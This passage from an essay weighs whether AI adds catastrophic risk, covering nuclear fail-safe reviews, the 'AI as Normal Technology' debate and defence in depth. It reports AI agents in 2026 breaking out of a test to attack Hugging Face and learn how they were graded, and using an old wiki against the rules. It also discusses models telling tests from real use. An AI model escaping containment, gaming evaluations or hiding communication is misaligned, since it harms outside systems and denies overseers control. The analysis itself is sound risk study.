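International limits on AI in nuclear command would be very hard to enforce, because an inspector cannot easily tell what a computer is doing. Lin therefore expects countries to manage the risks of their own systems. For this, NTI proposes fail-safe reviews, which are comprehensive, independent checks for ways that an accident, a mistake or an unauthorised person could cause a nuclear weapon to be used. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* points out that a country can carry out such a review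 without negotiating with anyone. The US Congress ordered one in 2022, and it ended in 2024, according to NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*.

NTI argues that every nuclear state now needs a review that covers AI. Earlier reviews may have assumed that systems behave largely as designed, that testing can validate them, and that human judgement is central to decisions. AI weakens all of these assumptions. NTI adds that the people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI, so a review would need both groups. Outsiders would find it hard to judge the review's quality because most of its findings would be secret. A review could sensibly start by listing every AI system whose output can reach a national leader, including systems used in ordinary intelligence work that are not usually considered nuclear.

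## From one safe system to the risk of AI as a whole

Suppose that every plant, clinic, taxi fleet and command system that adopts AI passes a fair comparison with its own baseline. It is tempting to conclude that AI as a whole adds no new catastrophic risk, but that conclusion needs two further premises:

1. Every AI-assisted system is at least as safe as its baseline.
2. A catastrophe from AI can start only in one of these systems, while it does the job that engineers assessed.
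3. Connecting these systems to each other makes none of them less safe.
4. Therefore, AI adds no new catastrophic risk.

Even if engineers made the first premise true everywhere, the second and third would still be doubtful.

### Where the argument breaks down

Some AI systems do a job that nobody did before. For example, a swarm of agents that searches the world's software for weaknesses day and night has no predecessor. It can only be compared with having no such system, so any chance of catastrophe it brings is added risk. French rules accept a dedicated safety study in such cases, but this would be hard to carry out for a general-purpose model with so many possible uses.

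Links between systems can also create a danger that neither has alone. Imagine that each of the company's 1,000 reactors gets an AI that starts batches when electricity is cheap, and that the local grid gets an AI that sets the price. Engineers compare each with its baseline and find nothing wrong. But about once in ten years a price cut makes so many reactors start at once that the grid fails, and every cooling pump stops. Without AI, the 1,000 reactors have 0.1 explosions a year between them. If the operator and the shutdown still fail together on 1 upset in 1,000, the blackouts add

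0.1 blackouts a year × 1,000 reactors × 0.001 = 0.1 explosions a year

so explosions become twice as frequent. Each team of engineers did its work correctly, but assumed that everything outside its own system would behave as before.

Safety engineers can analyse problems of this kind with the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which treats machines, people and organisations as one control structure. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies it to AI. The method helps only if somebody can study the whole structure, but in this example the reactor company and the grid operator would each see only half.

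The second premise does not account for misuse. The reactor's engineers cannot stop a stranger from using the same model to plan a poisoning. Suppose that controls on dangerous chemicals stop 99 attempts in 100, and that AI raises the number of serious attempts from one a decade to ten. The controls would be as effective as before, but a successful attack would happen about once a century instead of once every 1,000 years.

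AI can also act outside the system in which people assessed it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the immediate consequences were limited, but that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems during tests that year.

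*A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that many critics blame such events on the companies' poor security. An engineer could likewise reply that the test was an AI-assisted system, which OpenAI should have assessed and isolated. That reply defends the second premise but makes the first much harder to satisfy, because the first premise now covers every experiment in every laboratory.

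### Why AI might still be a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), makes the best-known case that society can manage these dangers with familiar tools. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but over decades, and they think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

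Their argument about accidents starts from evidence that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that a complex model is hard to test for every situation it will meet. A sepsis-warning tool made by the company Epic seemed accurate in internal checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is no use for an early warning.

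Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulators to keep adoption slow in dangerous work, which gives developers time to find faults. They also expect carelessness to cost companies money. Of four driverless-car developers, Waymo reportedly had a strong safety culture and did best commercially. Cruise lost its licence, Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and Tesla faced lawsuits.

Where the market fails, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on regulation. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety, because the harm fell on other people. Laws that made the companies bear the cost of that harm ended this competition. Narayanan and Kapoor say social media went worse, because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm and regulators acted slowly.

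"AI as Normal Technology" largely proposes safeguards that engineers already use, such as limited access, monitoring and automatic cut-outs. It argues against having a person approve every decision, because the person would end up approving decisions without properly checking them, or the company would lose business to a competitor that skips the check. A September 2025 post in the newsletter of the same name says that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

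They would likewise put the main defences against misuse outside the model. A model writing a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so email filters and secure browsers have to stop the fraud. Controls on dangerous materials should stop a bioterrorist whether or not they use AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the most speculative of these risks is catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes disaster by acting against its developers' intentions. They argue that an AI has to earn trust in steps. If a robot was told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and stole them, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone let it run something important. They see deception by AI as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI to detect lies.

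This reasoning works well for an AI whose failures are visible, but less well for one that can recognise a test, because that AI might pass every easy stage and then behave differently when the stakes are real.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make large concessions in the essay. They leave out military AI completely, so their case doesn't cover nuclear command. They describe what they think is the median outcome and give no probability for worse ones. They accept that one company's failure could be catastrophic if, for example, its AI agent controlled almost every consumer device. They later added in the newsletter that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones.

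### What the critics say

The fullest reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. The reply argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and adds that this use mostly bypassed the hospitals' formal procedures.

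Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter that surveys of this kind mix risky uses with mundane ones, such as transcribing notes. In a 2024 American Medical Association survey, only about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Malpractice law, professional codes and rules for medical devices also discourage recklessness. American nuclear plants likewise adopted AI quickly for paperwork but kept it away from operations.

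Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is therefore fairly convincing for ordinary accidents, but less so for catastrophes, because a single reckless user of a powerful system may be enough to cause one, however careful the average user is.

The disagreement about control is mostly about how capable AI will become. The AI Futures Project accepts that outside controls can work while AI is close to human ability, but expects them to fail against a much more capable AI. Similarly, a good password stops an ordinary thief but not a foreign intelligence service, which will find another way in. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison because they don't expect AI to become meaningfully more capable than people using AI.

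*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that the most concrete catastrophic risk doesn't require a misaligned AI. If AI reduces the skill required to design and make a pathogen, more people can try. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the same controls on materials help against all of these people, but more attempts would still mean more successful attacks, as with the poisoner.

Later in 2025 the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems. The optimistic forecast therefore assumes that companies and governments will show this restraint. Narayanan and Kapoor also accepted that their view would be wrong if AI that matches top humans at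 virtually everything were built and adopted within a decade.

### How the forecasts have fared

In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) reviewed their own record in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They admitted that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular fields, such as hacking.

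The admission about precautions is the most damaging to Kapoor and Narayanan's original argument, which relied on companies' self-interest. They report that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how a test was grading them. Other OpenAI agents broke the rules by communicating through an old wiki. Known methods of control would have prevented the attack, but OpenAI had not taken adequate precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan also sound less relaxed about control than they did a year earlier. They now call it an unsolved problem that needs much more investment, though they remain cautiously optimistic.

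They argue that events have supported another of their predictions, that dangerous behaviour would become visible before it could do serious harm. The agents were bad at hiding their tracks, the damage was small and the public reacted fiercely. This counts in their favour, since society got a warning. The evidence would be stronger if the known cases were a fair sample, but they would not include an agent that hid its tracks well.

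Recent results also weaken their prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025. The prediction still holds on this measure, but only narrowly, because AI has not passed the professionals.

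Recursive self-improvement matters more. Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement causes a break with the past. In September 2025, he and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to it. In November 2026, the independent evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI's help with research. AI is not yet improving itself without people, but this is a step towards the condition under which Narayanan and Kapoor say they are most likely to be wrong.

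### Defence in depth for a whole society

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, recommends defence in depth for AI, which means using several layers of safeguards because no single one is reliable enough. For example, developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor how people use it.

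The experts also describe gaps in these layers. Users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, users can remove its safeguards and run it without monitoring, and the developer can't recall it. Tests before release may miss dangerous abilities because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The experts therefore expect the layers to miss some failures, and recommend that societies prepare to withstand them, for example by strengthening critical infrastructure.

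Defence in depth also requires a distinct event that a protective layer can detect and stop. There is no such event when AI slowly concentrates power in a few companies or erodes trust in the news. Narayanan and Kapoor think these gradual harms are more important than the catastrophic ones.

For catastrophes, they prefer resilience, which means limiting the damage from a shock and recovering from it. This works only if enough survives to recover. Learning from failure has the same limit, which is why Bloomfield and Rushby consider it unsuitable where a failure would be irreversible. Engineers could study the wreck after a steamboat's boiler exploded and build better boilers for the rest, but nobody could do the same after a catastrophe that destroyed civilisation.

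Suppose a new technology has a 1 in 50 chance of a serious accident each year, and engineers halve this chance after every accident. If the accidents are survivable, the technology soon becomes fairly safe. If the first accident is irreversible, engineers never get to reduce the risk, and the chance of disaster within 40 years is about 55%.

Engineers can also learn from near misses, and the attack on Hugging Face may be a useful one. The case for waiting therefore depends largely on whether smaller failures of the same kind will come before an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to. The case is much weaker for failures that might give no warning, such as an AI that behaves well until it has the power to misbehave.

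### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Premise 1 is easier to meet if people lower the standard. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) argues that this is happening. During the Cold War, the first risk analyses of nuclear systems helped establish thresholds for how much risk society would accept, and engineers still judge dangerous and military systems against them. Governments have not agreed on such thresholds for AI.

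According to Khlaaf and West, AI companies and AI safety organisations have filled the gap with their own thresholds. They justify these by appealing to an arms race and to speculative existential risks, and they replace established safety methods with vaguer ones. Khlaaf and West warn that this speeds up military use of AI at a lower standard of safety, and so weakens the national security it is meant to protect. They want militaries to hold AI to the thresholds that already apply to their other systems.

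Talk of an AI race has continued. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins AI "wins", as Sinha (2026) reports in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*.

The opposing view is that regulators still set the thresholds that matter. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most dangerous industries have rules that apply with or without AI, and that aviation regulators have not lowered their standards to encourage its use. They also argue that countries have little reason to compete by relaxing safety rules, because a badly run plant mostly harms the country that allowed it. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but not nuclear power stations. In their view, the United States and China were competing to develop models, not to install them carelessly.

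The attack on Hugging Face has also led to inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, according to Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They warn that calling the agents "rogue" could help the company's defence by drawing attention away from its managers' decisions.

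These two positions conflict less than they seem to. Khlaaf and West write mainly about military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor exclude. For a chemical plant or an airliner, the regulator's threshold probably holds, because a company can't get a licence just because its competitors are rushing. But a general-purpose model that a company is still testing isn't part of a licensed industry like these, and the inquiries into OpenAI could begin only after the attack.

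### What a net comparison would have to count

AI may also prevent catastrophes, and refusing it would mean giving up this protection. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how Google added language models to tools that search open-source software for flaws, so that defenders can fix them before anyone exploits them. AI can also improve the screening of orders for dangerous genetic sequences. Both camps in the joint statement agree that wider use of AI may help people defend against cyberattacks and other threats.

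The size of the benefit is uncertain. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought automatic searches for software flaws tended to favour defenders. By September 2026 they thought it plausible that more capable agents would upset that balance, and they called for urgent action.

Suppose the yearly chance of a global catastrophe from all causes other than AI is 2 in 1,000, and that AI cuts this to 1.5 in 1,000 by helping defenders. Total risk then falls only if AI adds less than 0.5 in 1,000 of new risk a year.

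| New risk from AI, per year | Total risk with AI, per year | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.51 in 1,000 | About a quarter lower |
| 1 in 2,000 | 2 in 1,000 | The same |
| 1 in 100 | 11.5 in 1,000 | Nearly six times as high |

The strong form of the claim is false in every row, since AI always adds some new catastrophic risk. But in the first row, the world is still safer with AI than without it. Someone who objects to any new risk would reject AI in that case and leave everyone in more danger.

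Judging the risk of AI as a whole requires a broader comparison than judging one system. It should count only the difference AI makes, so it should leave out attacks that would have succeeded anyway. It has to include the links between systems, the growth in their number and the harm done by people working outside any safety case. It should weigh severity as well as probability, because a catastrophe that people can recover from is not equivalent to one they can't. The result also depends on who gives up AI, because a country that does so while others carry on loses the benefits but still faces most of the risk.

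Delaying adoption is another option. With the same figures, suppose AI adds a new risk of 0.4 in 1,000 a year. Adding up the yearly risks over 40 years gives about 8% without AI and 7.6% if people adopt it at once. If they wait five years and reduce the new risk to 0.1 in 1,000 in that time, the total falls to 6.6%. If they wait without reducing the new risk, the total is about 7.7%. In this example, waiting could lower the total much more than it could raise it, but the balance would shift if AI's benefits were larger.

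Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations as a basis for policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but AI catastrophe has no past cases and no precise model. Forecasters' estimates of it often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish risks that research might show to be zero, such as an asteroid whose path may prove harmless, from risks like nuclear war that stay uncertain until we see what happens. They put catastrophic misalignment in the first group and call it speculative.

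The AI Futures Project replies that estimates of the risk of nuclear war are nearly as disputed. Two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. Being unsure whether a risk is zero doesn't justify treating it as zero. The Project also points to early March 2020, when some people dismissed the new coronavirus because the worst forecasts relied on unproven assumptions.

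Both sides are partly right. The table's last column ranges from a clear improvement to a disaster depending on one number that nobody can measure, so the calculation cannot settle whether to adopt AI. It can still show which facts would change the answer. Some measures are worthwhile in every row of the table. Narayanan and Kapoor list early warning systems, compulsory incident reporting and whistleblower protection. A shutdown that works without AI belongs on the same list.

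Limiting who may build or obtain powerful AI is a harder choice. If the last row is closest to the truth, strict limits could prevent a catastrophe. If the first row is closest, Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to such limits is strong. The limits would keep useful tools from defenders and make many companies depend on the same few models, so one flaw could affect them all.
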